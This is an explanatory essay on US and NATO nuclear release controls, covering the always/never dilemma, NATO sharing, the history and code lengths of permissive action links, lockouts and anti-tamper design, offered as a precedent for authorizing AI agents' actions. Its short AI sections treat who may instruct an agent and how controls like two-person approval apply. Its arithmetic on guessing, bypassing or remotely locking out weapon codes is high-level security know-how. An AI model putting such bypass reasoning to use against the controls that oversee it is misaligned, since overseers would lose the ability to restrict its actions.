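# Nuclear command-and-control authentication as a precedent for authorizing AI actions

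## What nuclear release controls are meant to do

Nuclear release controls are the locks, codes, procedures and legal rules that a nuclear-armed state uses to keep its weapons ready for the people entitled to order their use and unavailable to everyone else. "Release" is the military term for permission to use a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the controls are part of a much larger system called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in it, including early-warning satellites, radars, radio links and airborne command posts. Most of this equipment is for informing the president and transmitting orders. The release controls have the narrower job of determining whether an order is valid and whether a weapon will work when somebody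 tries to use it.

Several controls on artificial intelligence resemble nuclear release controls. AI companies require two people to approve certain steps, researchers have proposed locks on AI chips that several parties would have to open together, and developers write rules on whose instructions an AI system should follow. How far the nuclear controls can guide these newer ones depends first on what the nuclear controls were for.

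### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear release controls are meant to ensure that a weapon always works when properly ordered and never works otherwise, but meeting one requirement tends to weaken the other. This problem is usually called the always/never dilemma, a name that comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, who used it in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992–93). Feaver explained the reasoning behind each requirement in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his 2017 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

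"Always" follows from deterrence. If an adversary believed that a clever first strike would leave American weapons unusable, it would have a strong reason to strike first, and early in a crisis. A weapon that fails to fire is therefore not necessarily the safe result, and Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that "fails impotent". "Never" follows from the size of the harm, because a single detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilization. The United States therefore spends heavily both on communications that survive an attack and training for every level of command to respond, and on sensors, locks and authentication procedures that stop a weapon from going off.

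Efforts to ensure that nuclear weapons can be fired when ordered conflict with efforts to prevent unauthorized or mistaken use. Feaver's example is pre-delegation, permission given in advance to subordinates to act under stated conditions. If commanders in the field hold both the permission and the means to fire, an enemy gains little by killing the leadership in the capital, but more people could fire without a proper order or out of confusion. Keeping the means in the capital reduces that risk, but the capital may be destroyed before the forces receive what they need to fire.

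The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, also mentions an "always/never rule" among insiders, and it sets numerical limits for part of the "never" half. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a credible accident, such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. These limits concern fires, lightning and collisions. The chapter gives no limit for deliberate unauthorized use, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate that probability, because a thief or a renegade officer looks for weak points. Release controls are mostly meant to stop such people, so engineers can't certify them the way they certify a fuse.

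The dilemma's two aims do not always conflict. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* includes both in one definition: measures that ensure timely authorized use "while precluding or delaying" unauthorized detonation. Better communications, for instance, serve both aims by letting a government hold the codes longer without losing the ability to respond. Feaver told the senators that earlier leaders had found improvements that did not worsen the dilemma, but that no single balance is best, because the right one changes with technology and with the enemy a country faces.

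Nuclear release controls are also meant to ensure civilian control, in addition to ensuring that weapons always work and never misfire. Feaver and Geers (2017) call these three demands a "trilemma" in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Generals could run an arsenal that met the other two demands and still be making a decision that belonged to elected leaders.

### Positive and negative control

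Specialists sort the measures themselves by which half they serve. Positive control means measures that ensure authorized use happens. Negative control means measures that prevent unauthorized use. A backup radio link is positive control, and a coded lock on the weapon is negative control. (Official American usage is looser. The Department of Defense also writes "positive control" for a secure hold on a weapon, which includes keeping intruders away from it.)

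The balance is clearest when the leadership stops communicating. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes forces that then "fail safe", because nobody can fire without input from the centre, and forces that "fail deadly", because the people holding the weapons can fire on their own. Scholars call the first arrangement assertive and the second delegative. Narang, then a political scientist at MIT, thinks these labels have misled people, himself included, because a state can be strict in peacetime and permissive a few days into a war. In his account, every state eventually gives whoever holds its weapons the ability to use them, and it is more useful to ask when this happens: in peacetime, early in a conflict, in the middle, or near the end. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that giving lower-level commanders this ability early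 in a crisis endangers stability between the states involved.

Narang defines delegation as giving up the *ability* to use a weapon, "irrespective of the authority to do so", so a crew can have either the ability or the permission to fire without having the other. He also notes that coded locks only ever offered delay. A negative control gives guards or commanders time to respond, so it is much less useful when nobody is going to respond.

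### Five questions behind one order

When an order to use a weapon arrives, a release system has to settle five things:

1. Who is speaking?
2. Is the message genuine?
3. May this person decide this?
4. Can whoever holds the device physically use it?
5. Will the people involved cooperate?

It is easy to run these together, and everyday talk of "the nuclear codes" does exactly that. A safe-deposit box at a bank pulls them apart. Suppose the branch receives a letter, signed by the holder of a box, asking the staff to open it and give the contents to a courier. A clerk can compare the signature with the one on file. That helps to establish who signed, but somebody may have changed the courier's name afterwards. Suppose the signature and the text are both sound. The holder may still have no right to empty the box, because a court has frozen it, or because it belongs to a company whose rules call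 for two directors. The lock is a separate matter. If the box needs one key from the bank and one from the customer, a thief with both keys can open it without satisfying anybody about anything, while the rightful owner who has lost her key can satisfy everybody and still not get in. And a clerk who finds the whole business odd may refuse to fetch the bank's key. (The bank has its own small always/never problem: each extra check keeps out some thieves, and now and then keeps out an owner who needs her passport today.)

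Authentication means checking that an order really comes from the person or office it claims to come from. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president first identifies himself to military officials with codes unique to him, then gives the launch order. The speaker and the message need separate protection. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook on security engineering, illustrates this with a toy scheme that gives fair protection against an impostor but none against someone who alters a real order. A commander and a subordinate agree that every order will be a three-digit number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Even numbers mean an attack on one country, and odd numbers an attack on another. The secret key is the remainder and which country is even. An enemy who has taken over the line and knows the scheme but not the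 key has a 1 in 337 chance of inventing an order that passes. But if he intercepts a real order, 012, he can add 337 and send 349 instead. The remainder is still 12, so the subordinate accepts the order, but the number is now odd, so he attacks the wrong country.

Authorization is a decision to allow an action, made by someone entitled to make it. An authentic order is legitimate if it is also lawful and within the issuer's powers. A circuit cannot measure authorization or legitimacy. Anderson reports that American designers settled on three conditions for a detonation, "authorization, environment, intent": the president or a lawful successor has authorized the use, the weapon has sensed the physical conditions of a real delivery, and the officer in command has unambiguously ordered it. In early weapons, though, "authorization" meant entering a four-digit code, which anyone who had the code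 could do, whether or not the president had authorized the use.

People have to apply a wider test. The Congressional Research Service quotes Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, on the duty of service members to follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". A code can help show that an order came from competent authority, but not that it is legal. That gap matters a good deal in a country whose president has sole authority, the power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. Pre-delegation creates a similar gap lower in the chain of command, because an unauthorized order from a commander with advance permission would pass every authentication check. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander must hold everything needed to issue a valid launch order, and so can make an unauthorized one look authorized to everyone below.

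Custody here means physical possession of a weapon or component, which may be separate from the right or the ability to use it. The Department of Defense instead defines custody as responsibility for controlling a weapon's transfer and movement and access to it. In the simplest arrangement, whoever has custody can fire. A coded lock separates custody from the ability to fire, and so does storing a weapon's parts in different places. The reason for separating them is political as much as technical. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein 2019), a historian's study of who should hold the power to order nuclear use, describes a norm that developed over the twentieth century that using a nuclear weapon is a political decision, so it should not fall to anyone who merely has physical access to one. Wellerstein adds that this was far from obvious in the first ten years or so of nuclear weapons.

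Feaver divides the controls into hardware, such as locks; software, meaning the rules on matters such as who holds the codes; and "wetware", the human beings. In his view, software trumps hardware and wetware trumps both. To meet the "always" and "never" requirements, crews must be willing to carry out a terrible order and to refuse a wrong one. The Department of Defense screens and re-evaluates everyone with unescorted access to a weapon. It also applies a two-person rule, under which no one person may be able to carry out a critical step alone, and each of the two must know the task well enough to spot an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. Tight control can backfire through what Feaver calls the "paradox of control". The more leaders restrict their subordinates, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to invent work-arounds that the leaders don't know about.

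### Why AI raises the same questions

AI systems that act on instructions can now do serious damage, so someone must decide which instructions are valid. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. It receives instructions as text, which can come from the company that built it, the business that deployed it, the person using it, another agent, or a web page it reads. The five questions apply to AI agents with little rewording. A verified employee may still give an instruction that exceeds their authority. Someone who steals a copy of the model has custody of it, even if the rules give them no authority over it. The question about cooperation changes most, because the AI itself may fill the role of a nuclear launch crew, and nobody has decades of experience screening and training AI systems for that role.

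### What a precedent can offer

One reason to study nuclear controls is that people have seriously tried to break their designs. Anderson describes hostile penetration attempts by competing agencies, unannounced inspections, and examinations that staff may have to retake at any hour. Some of the results are also used outside that field. Research on authentication codes for nuclear command contributed to Galois/Counter Mode, now the most common way of running a block cipher in modern encryption suites.

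The nuclear precedent also includes documented failures, which may be the more useful part of it. Anderson writes that until 2007 the US Air Force reasoned that if one person misses an error one time in ten, five people checking in turn will miss it one time in 100,000. That year, a plane flew six live warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Every check along the way had failed, and the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist of their own. The calculation holds only if the checkers fail independently, and people who know that four others are checking tend to check less carefully.

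The record cannot prove that a design will work elsewhere, and it does not fully prove that the controls work even for nuclear weapons. No state has fought the war its "always" measures exist for, and Narang observes that nobody can fully test such a system until it is needed. On the "never" side, Feaver counts no truly catastrophic accident but "far too many close calls", so luck remains part of the explanation. The evidence also leans heavily American because, as Wellerstein notes, no other nuclear power has released so much. The devices always relied on armed guards around the locks and screened crews who held the codes, so copying the locks alone would not reproduce the same protection.

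Feaver and Geers applied the nuclear experience of pre-delegation to cyber conflict and found that the analogy held only in part. In both cases, attacks come fast and by surprise, and only trained specialists can handle the technology. But cyber weapons pose no immediate apocalyptic threat, and American networks are under some form of attack almost all the time, so Feaver and Geers concluded that the always/never dilemma would not apply to cyber conflict in quite the same way. A comparison with AI also needs to be made feature by feature.

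The nuclear cases are NATO's shared weapons and their first locks, the permissive action link (a coded lock developed from those first locks), the path of a US order and the president's sole authority over it, Soviet and Russian unlock codes, Britain's letters of last resort, and storing warheads apart from missiles. The AI cases are shared locks on chips, two-person approval and agent permissions inside AI companies, and attempts to use AI to check whether an order is legitimate.

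## NATO nuclear sharing and the first locks on weapons

Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in allied countries for the allies' aircraft to deliver in a war. When the arrangement began in the late 1950s, Americans guarded the warheads while allied crews operated the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. The problems this caused led to the development of the coded lock.

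In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered NATO allies warheads "under U.S. custody". American forces would release them to NATO commanders if war broke out. The Atomic Energy Act, which barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, did not contain the word "custody". NATO's military headquarters defined it as enough control over access that nobody could get at a weapon without authorization except by force, but didn't specify how much force.

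### Two keys in Britain

One early answer was a two-key system for the American Thor missiles that the United States and Britain agreed in February 1958 to station on British soil. The missiles could reach the Soviet Union. A British unit operated the missile, an American officer had charge of the warhead, and a launch required both sides to turn a key. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the purpose was to prevent either government from acting alone. The warheads reached England in October 1958, and crews mounted them on the missiles in 1959.

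This dual-key arrangement gave each government a physical veto that did not depend on the other's promises. But both keys were at the launch site, so anyone who overpowered the American officer would have had everything needed for a launch. That risk seemed tolerable in Britain, but within two years the same kind of custody had spread to countries that Congress trusted less.

### The inspection of 1960

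In 1958 officials assured Congress that American forces would store nuclear components apart from allied aircraft and missiles. But in January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, decided to put allied strike forces on quick reaction alert with complete weapons aboard. The procedures took effect in July, and nobody had told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress.

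That winter, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and scientists from the weapons laboratories visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Representative Chet Holifield, who had led the trip, sent the results to President Kennedy in a letter the following February (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonation under what he called a "fictional" custody system.

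According to a later account that is vague on details, the visitors found aircraft in Germany and Turkey loaded with working nuclear weapons, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a single American sentry on the tarmac. The sentry at the German airfield was eighteen and had a carbine. Somebody asked him what he would do if the pilot took off without American permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the trip, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

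Holifield was still angry in September 1962, when General Lyman Lemnitzer, soon to be NATO's commander, came before a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). Holifield told him that American custody had been "just a token custody", because for practical purposes the allies had the weapons. He worried about sabotage, espionage, and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which part of an allied army would seize the weapons on its soil. He also mentioned the recent attempt to assassinate the French president, Charles de Gaulle, in which a bullet had passed within inches of him. Holifield doubted that anyone could say who would govern France after de Gaulle.

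### From a sentry to a code

On the trip, Agnew proposed an electronic device with a master control in American hands. In effect, this moved the second key off the base. Even if an allied unit had the aircraft and the bomb and overpowered the guard, it would still lack a number that someone else kept elsewhere. The laboratories set to work quickly, and Sandia, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of weapons, built a prototype. It was first called a "prescribed action link". The designers later changed "prescribed" to "permissive", partly because officers disliked how the original sounded.

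In a 1961 paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, concluded that existing custody and control of nuclear weapons were satisfactory, according to National Security Archive notes reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*. John Pender, a State Department lawyer who read the paper, had the uneasy feeling that units in the field meant to use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

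Kennedy shared some of this unease and wondered whether the arrangements were even legal. The National Security Archive credits him and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, with halting further shipments of weapons for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. Kennedy's military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that the president could not transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or the approval of both houses of Congress, but could place weapons with an American commander while withholding the decision to use them. A lock would physically enforce this separation between holding a weapon and having the authority to use it.

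### What Kennedy ordered in June 1962

On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying suitable locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether for allied or American forces. He also asked for urgent research on more advanced locks. The order did not cover missiles and bombers based in the United States.

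Attached to it was a paper by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, which is more interesting than the order. Wiesner began by asking what a lock was for, and he gave four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a single deranged person
2. meeting the legal and political requirement of US control
3. stopping unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or actual combat
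4. making sure that a weapon could not be used after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it

He thought existing measures already met the first objective, at least partly. He left the legal question to others. For the third objective, he expected the available equipment to "deter" unauthorized use, a weaker word than "prevent". The fourth could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, so the first locks were never meant to defeat a well-equipped thief who had plenty of time.

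Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number before the weapon would work. Bombs that were hard to refit would instead get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which had to be inserted to arm the weapon. Crews would keep the plugs for those bombs and for short-range weapons in safes built to destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a tiny warhead that infantry fired from a recoilless gun, was the one weapon that never got a lock under this plan. The locks were too heavy for it, according to the notes that OpEdNews reprinted. Later generations of locks were much more capable.

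Wiesner gave Kennedy five programmes of increasing breadth. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, four per squadron, and would be finished by June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest, which also covered American forces, including carrier aircraft in European waters, and would take until August 1964. The National Security Archive's historians suspect that the narrowest option was rejected because it singled out the allies. It was also rejected for a practical reason, since Wiesner's third objective named "our own" forces alongside allied ones.

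The breadth of the order annoyed the committee that had prompted it. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the laboratories and the White House had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He wanted locks where foreigners might seize a weapon but saw no use for them on American ships, where they might cause delay. He also objected to treating all allies alike and thought the treatment of each country should depend on its stability and security.

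### Why the military resisted, and why it gave way

Lemnitzer accepted that locks served a purpose in some places, but he feared that a rushed device might in effect disarm his own side. Communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and American troops might be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. The Joint Chiefs had already argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first.

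The worry was reasonable. Holifield recalled a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. If the unlock code had to come over the same lines, a telephone failure would have prevented the base from unlocking its weapons.

Wiesner's paper contained a good reply. A unit that obeys the rules already waits for an order, and the message that carries the order can also carry the code. On this view, the lock reduces readiness mainly where people expect to fire without hearing from anyone, which is the case Pender feared. The reply is incomplete, because a code can be garbled or lost when a simple "go" would have got through. But Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes. In a crisis, the president could release them to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the readiness of 1962. The same hardware could therefore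 serve either side of the always/never dilemma, depending on who held the codes.

The services eventually accepted locks because they made it safer to disperse weapons. Weapons packed into a few well-guarded sites are easy to destroy or capture, but locked weapons could go out to many sites in a time of tension without the United States losing control of them. Kennedy had also explicitly linked locks to new shipments, making them one of the conditions for generals who wanted more weapons in Europe. In April 1962 he approved new shipments for allied forces, and in the same order he told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, to develop the locks as fast as it could. Officials explained the resumption of shipments to Holifield and his colleagues on 1 May, at the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962).

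### Jupiters without locks

The Cuban missile crisis began four months after Kennedy's order. By then some weapons in Europe had locks, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which could reach the Soviet Union, did not. Turkey controlled the missiles and the United States controlled the warheads.

Kennedy feared that somebody might fire one of the missiles in Turkey without his permission, perhaps in reply to a Soviet attack on the sites. He had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than allow an unauthorized launch. As with Agnew's advice to the sentry, the last safeguard was an American on the spot who was willing to destroy the weapon in time. Such an order depends on someone seeing the attempt early, understanding it correctly and acting against an ally during a crisis.

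The United States removed the Jupiters from Turkey by April 1963, as part of the secret bargain that ended the crisis, so they never became a test of the lock. Wiesner had expected to have them fitted two months later at the earliest.

### The slow roll-out

The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online archive, lists a March 1963 White House order that gave the locks "Highest National Priority". It also lists a July 1964 Pentagon letter about a modified installation, written a month before the broadest programme was due to finish.

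Ten years later, many of the shorter-range weapons in Europe still had no permissive action link. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned this in 1974, when two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, came into armed conflict. He also learned that some military commanders in the two countries wanted those weapons. This was close to the danger Holifield had described, except that the likely target was another ally. Equipping the remaining weapons with links took two more years.

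Even then, the weapons counted as "equipped" included many with mechanical combination locks, the type that Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on them. The delay suggests that the original inspection, the president's personal interest and the fear of a particular ally did more to advance the programme than its formal priority. It also means that for much of the Cold War the alliance relied on guards, procedures and luck where official policy called for a lock.

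### What each side holds today

The sharing arrangement now uses one type of weapon, the B61 gravity bomb. American personnel guard the bombs in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, and the United States controls the unlock codes. Several host countries supply the aircraft and the pilots, who train for the mission with dummy weapons. In wartime an American team would hand over a bomb only after receiving a valid order.

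| Party | What it holds | What it can block | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bombs, guards and unlock codes | Any use of the bombs, by withholding the order or the code | Make an allied squadron fly the mission |
| Host state with a nuclear role | Base, aircraft and crews | A mission by its own aircraft | Arm a bomb, even one under its own aircraft's wing |
| Other allies that take part in consultation | A voice in the decision | Political agreement, but nothing physical | Order, arm or deliver a weapon |

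The host country has a real but limited veto. It can keep its own pilots on the ground and make its bases hard to use, but it cannot stop the United States from launching a nuclear strike from a submarine or a bomber based elsewhere, which could still bring retaliation against the host. This is why the allies have spent so much effort on promises of consultation.

Those promises have always had an escape clause. According to the National Security Archive, President Truman promised the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, in December 1950 that he would consult London before any use of the bomb, except in response to an attack on the United States. Attlee asked for this in writing, but Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, it "wasn't made any better by writing it down". In 1952 the two governments agreed that they would decide jointly on the use of American bases in Britain,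 but only "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time".

A 1958 agreement between the two governments was more practical. If radar gave short warning of an attack, British and American bombers could take off at once, but they would not fly past a set line without further orders. This gave the president and the prime minister a few minutes to talk. At a NATO meeting in Athens in 1962, the United States and Britain promised to consult the whole alliance before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, "if time permits". The National Security Archive notes that the ministers expected to have time to consult after a conventional or small nuclear attack, but not after an unmistakable nuclear attack on Western Europe.

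NATO today describes a stronger procedure, in which its Nuclear Planning Group must give explicit political approval and the US president and British prime minister must authorize the mission. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a history of US launch authority, cites a 2024 Pentagon report reaffirming that the president still has sole authority on the American side. Nothing public suggests that the lock on a B61 bomb needs any input from the Planning Group. The lock enforces American control, but the allies' say over the weapon's use depends mostly on the president keeping his word under pressure.

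### Incirlik, July 2016

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow the government. Incirlik air base, in southern Turkey, held an estimated 50 American B61 nuclear bombs at the time. Tanker aircraft from the base refuelled fighters that the plotters flew over Ankara. After the coup failed, the Turkish authorities closed the airspace and arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, on suspicion of taking part. They also cut off outside electricity to the base for about a week, so the American garrison ran on generators.

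There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs, so the episode tested only the assumptions around the lock. Host forces normally provide the outer security of such a base, but here their commander was a suspected rebel. The Americans could not freely fly the weapons out because the government they relied on had closed the airspace. In Germany or Turkey in 1960, host forces who suddenly changed sides might have had a usable nuclear weapon within minutes. In 2016, rebels would have had to get past American troops, into a vault, and past a lock whose code the Turkish side did not have.

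That is a large improvement, but Wiesner's fourth objective is still open to argument, because a lock does not stop a group from taking a bomb as leverage or for its nuclear material. Critics therefore concluded that the United States should remove the bombs from Incirlik. Those who wanted to keep them there answered that withdrawal would signal a break with Turkey, a concern the lock does not affect.

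### The position since 2025

Independent analysts estimated in 2025 that about 100 American nuclear bombs remained in Europe, at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The governments do not confirm the figures. The current model is the B61-12, a rebuilt B61 with a guided tail. Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that produces nuclear weapons, said in January 2025 that the B61-12s were "fully forward deployed".

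The Netherlands gave its F-35A fighters the nuclear role in June 2024, and Belgium, Germany and Italy have bought the same aircraft to replace older types in that role. Turkey has not, because the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 after it bought a Russian air-defence system. Turkey still hosts bombs, but it is unclear how much of a nuclear role its own air force retains.

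In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission, with deliveries planned before the end of the decade. Its existing F-35Bs cannot carry the bomb. Britain's own nuclear weapons are all carried on its submarines, so the Royal Air Force would depend on American bombs and codes for this mission. In the Thor years a British officer held a key to the missile, but under the new arrangement Britain can only refuse to fly. In July 2025 observers tracked a US transport flight to Lakenheath, in eastern England, and inferred that American bombs had returned to the country after more than fifteen years. Neither government has confirmed this.

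### What trust alone could not do

Without locks, the United States had two choices with each ally. It could store the warheads apart from the aircraft and risk allied squadrons being destroyed before they were armed, or it could put live weapons on the aircraft and rely on the pilot, his colonel and the next government to remain friendly. Holifield proposed judging the allies one by one. The United States would then have had to tell France or Italy, in effect, that it expected a coup there, and to revise its judgement after every election or assassination attempt.

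The lock let the allies take part on the same terms without passing that examination. They could keep aircraft ready and spread the weapons out, and a change of loyalty on one base would no longer give anyone a working bomb. In 1961, Pender had recognized part of this. He doubted that a lock would settle the legal argument over custody, since it couldn't keep anyone from seizing a weapon, but he thought it would "probably remove the primary motive for seizure". A pilot who took off without permission would be carrying a bomb he couldn't arm, so the sentry would have much less reason to shoot at the pilot or the bomb.

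## How permissive action links work

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the correct code. Kennedy ordered the first of several generations of these locks for NATO's weapons in 1962. The Department of Defense's definition also includes cables and equipment outside the weapon that operate the lock.

Not every American nuclear weapon has a permissive action link (PAL). Long-range missiles instead have coded controls on the launch system, and Navy weapons at sea went without PALs for a long time because a submarine is hard to capture and hard to reach by radio.

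### What is documented and what is inferred

The mechanism is mostly secret, though the code lengths, main features and intended results are public. A declassified 1961 memo by Harold Agnew, the physicist who had proposed the lock, describes a prototype in two parts. One was an accessible unit where people entered the code, and the other was deep inside the weapon and interrupted the arming circuits until it received the right signal.

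In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher then at AT&T Labs, reviewed the public evidence and concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work. He guessed that older models use rotors, like those in Second World War cipher machines, to control a set of switches on the power supply to the detonators. He suspected that newer ones use a microprocessor instead. Another popular theory is that the unlock code decrypts the timing data for the explosion, so the weapon cannot fire properly without the code. Bellovin found no published evidence for this and thought such a system would be very difficult to build.

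Bellovin's research began with a claim by Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the US National Security Agency. Frazer said that Kennedy's order had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s, in which each party has a public key that anyone may use and a private key it keeps secret. Bellovin found no sign that PALs use it, and their codes are far too short for any known public-key system. He thinks the agency may instead have invented the digital signature, which proves who sent a message, because an order to unlock a weapon needs that proof.

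### From three digits to twelve

American PALs are classed by letter. The code lengths in this table mostly follow the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), a public web reference.

| Generation | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | A combination that two people could share |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles, operated by a portable device that plugged into the weapon |
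| Category B | 4 digits | Entry from the cockpit, code checks, relocking and rekeying, and in later models a limit on wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | A longer code, with limited tries as standard |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes in one lock, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | A much longer code, with the multiple codes and limited tries of category D |

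The published lists have no category E, and many leave out C, which may just be a late model of B.

The mechanical locks introduced split knowledge, in which each of two people knew only half of the combination. In a five-digit version, both also knew the middle digit. Splitting the combination built the two-person rule into the lock, since neither person could open it alone without guessing the rest.

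The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a declassified description, calls the coded switches "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons. (The catalogue date is probably wrong, because the text mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.) When the document was written, category A switches protected the Pershing missile, while artillery shells and portable demolition charges still had mechanical locks.

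Category B suited bombs because it needed fewer wires and the crew could operate it from the cockpit. An aircraft with the right controls could therefore take off with its bombs still locked. The B-1 bomber lacked these controls, apparently to save money. When a B-1 was on alert, the PALs on its weapons were unlocked before take-off, and a separate system kept the crew from using the weapons until an authorization code arrived. Category B also allowed rekeying, so custodians could change a leaked code without replacing the lock.

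When each lock had only one code, releasing a code shared by many weapons for one of them released it for all. Giving every weapon its own code avoided this, but an order to unlock a hundred weapons then had to carry a hundred codes. Category D, originally designed for the warhead of the short-range Lance missile, reduced this problem by giving each lock six codes, any of which would allow arming. One transmission could then unlock a chosen group of weapons and leave the rest locked. A training code produced a useful response without unlocking anything, so crews could practise the procedure safely.

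Some accounts of category F also include an emergency stop and control over the size of the explosion, but the evidence for these features is thin. The long code and the limit on attempts to enter it are better established.

### Guessing the code

A thief can defeat a permissive action link by finding the code or by bypassing the link so that the weapon works without it. Longer codes and limits on wrong tries make the code harder to find but don't protect against a bypass.

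Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a thief can try one code every ten seconds and that a lock that limits wrong tries allows five. A four-digit lock has 10,000 codes, so without a limit, trying them all would take 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours. On average, the thief would succeed in half that time.

| Code length | Time to try every code | Chance of success in five tries |
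|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 28 hours | 1 in 2,000 |
| 6 digits | 116 days | 1 in 200,000 |
| 12 digits | about 317,000 years | 1 in 200 billion |

Adding two digits to the code increases the time needed to try every combination from a day to almost four months, but that gives little protection if the thief can keep the weapon hidden. Limiting the number of tries helps far more. With five guesses, the thief has a five-in-a-million chance of opening a six-digit lock, however long he keeps the weapon.

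Under split knowledge, someone who knows two of four digits has only 100 combinations left to try, which by the same arithmetic takes less than 17 minutes. Two-person control of a short code therefore depends heavily on a limit on tries or on somebody watching. Having several valid codes also makes guessing slightly easier. If all six unlock codes of a category D lock are in use, five guesses succeed about thirty times in a million, compared with five times in a million for a single code.

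### The price of a lockout

A limited-try lockout disables the device after too many wrong codes. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the lockout on late category B locks lasts until someone resets it. In weapons with categories D and F, too many wrong codes disable the weapon until it goes back to the weapons plant for reassembly, so it would be unusable in a war that lasted only hours.

Too many wrong codes trigger a lockout, whether they come from a thief or a tired officer with the wrong code sheet. An order might also arrive with one digit garbled, and even a careful crew would use up a try by entering it as received. Training, code checks and clear message formats reduce this risk. Designers can also allow extra tries for honest mistakes, but a thief would get those tries too.

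A saboteur who cannot detonate a bomb could still disable it by entering wrong codes until it locks. This gains him little if he is standing beside the weapon, because he could probably damage it in other ways. It matters more if he can enter codes remotely, since he could then disable weapons without getting past the guards.

The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order approved that August, calls this danger "denial of authorized use". The term means any unauthorized act that would prevent the authorized use or intended functionality of a nuclear weapon. The order addresses both sides of the always/never dilemma by requiring protection against denial of authorized use as well as deliberate unauthorized use. Officials must also check whether a control that helps one part of safety, security or use control harms another,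 and must document the trade-off.

### Going around the lock

A long code doesn't protect a weapon if a thief can cut the lock out of the circuit. The first PALs were simply attached to a weapon's electrical circuitry, and the designers recognized that a skilled person could bypass them. So they put the locks deep inside the weapon, where anyone trying to reach one would have to take the weapon apart and reassemble it. They also gave some switches misleading markings that would confuse anyone without the manual.

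Hiding the lock only delays a thief. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began working on a way to make interference ruin the weapon, rather than trying to build an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and later weapons with category D and F locks used the perfected design. A thief has to bypass the lock without triggering the protection around it, and if he fails, only the factory can repair the weapon. Designers of tamper-resistant computer chips use a similar principle.

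The Department of Defense confirms that an active protection system senses attempts to reach a weapon's critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. Some weapons lack this system. Like the lockout, it could disable a sound weapon if it reacts too readily. Its sensors must not respond to rough handling, or perhaps even to a nearby nuclear explosion, as if it were tampering.

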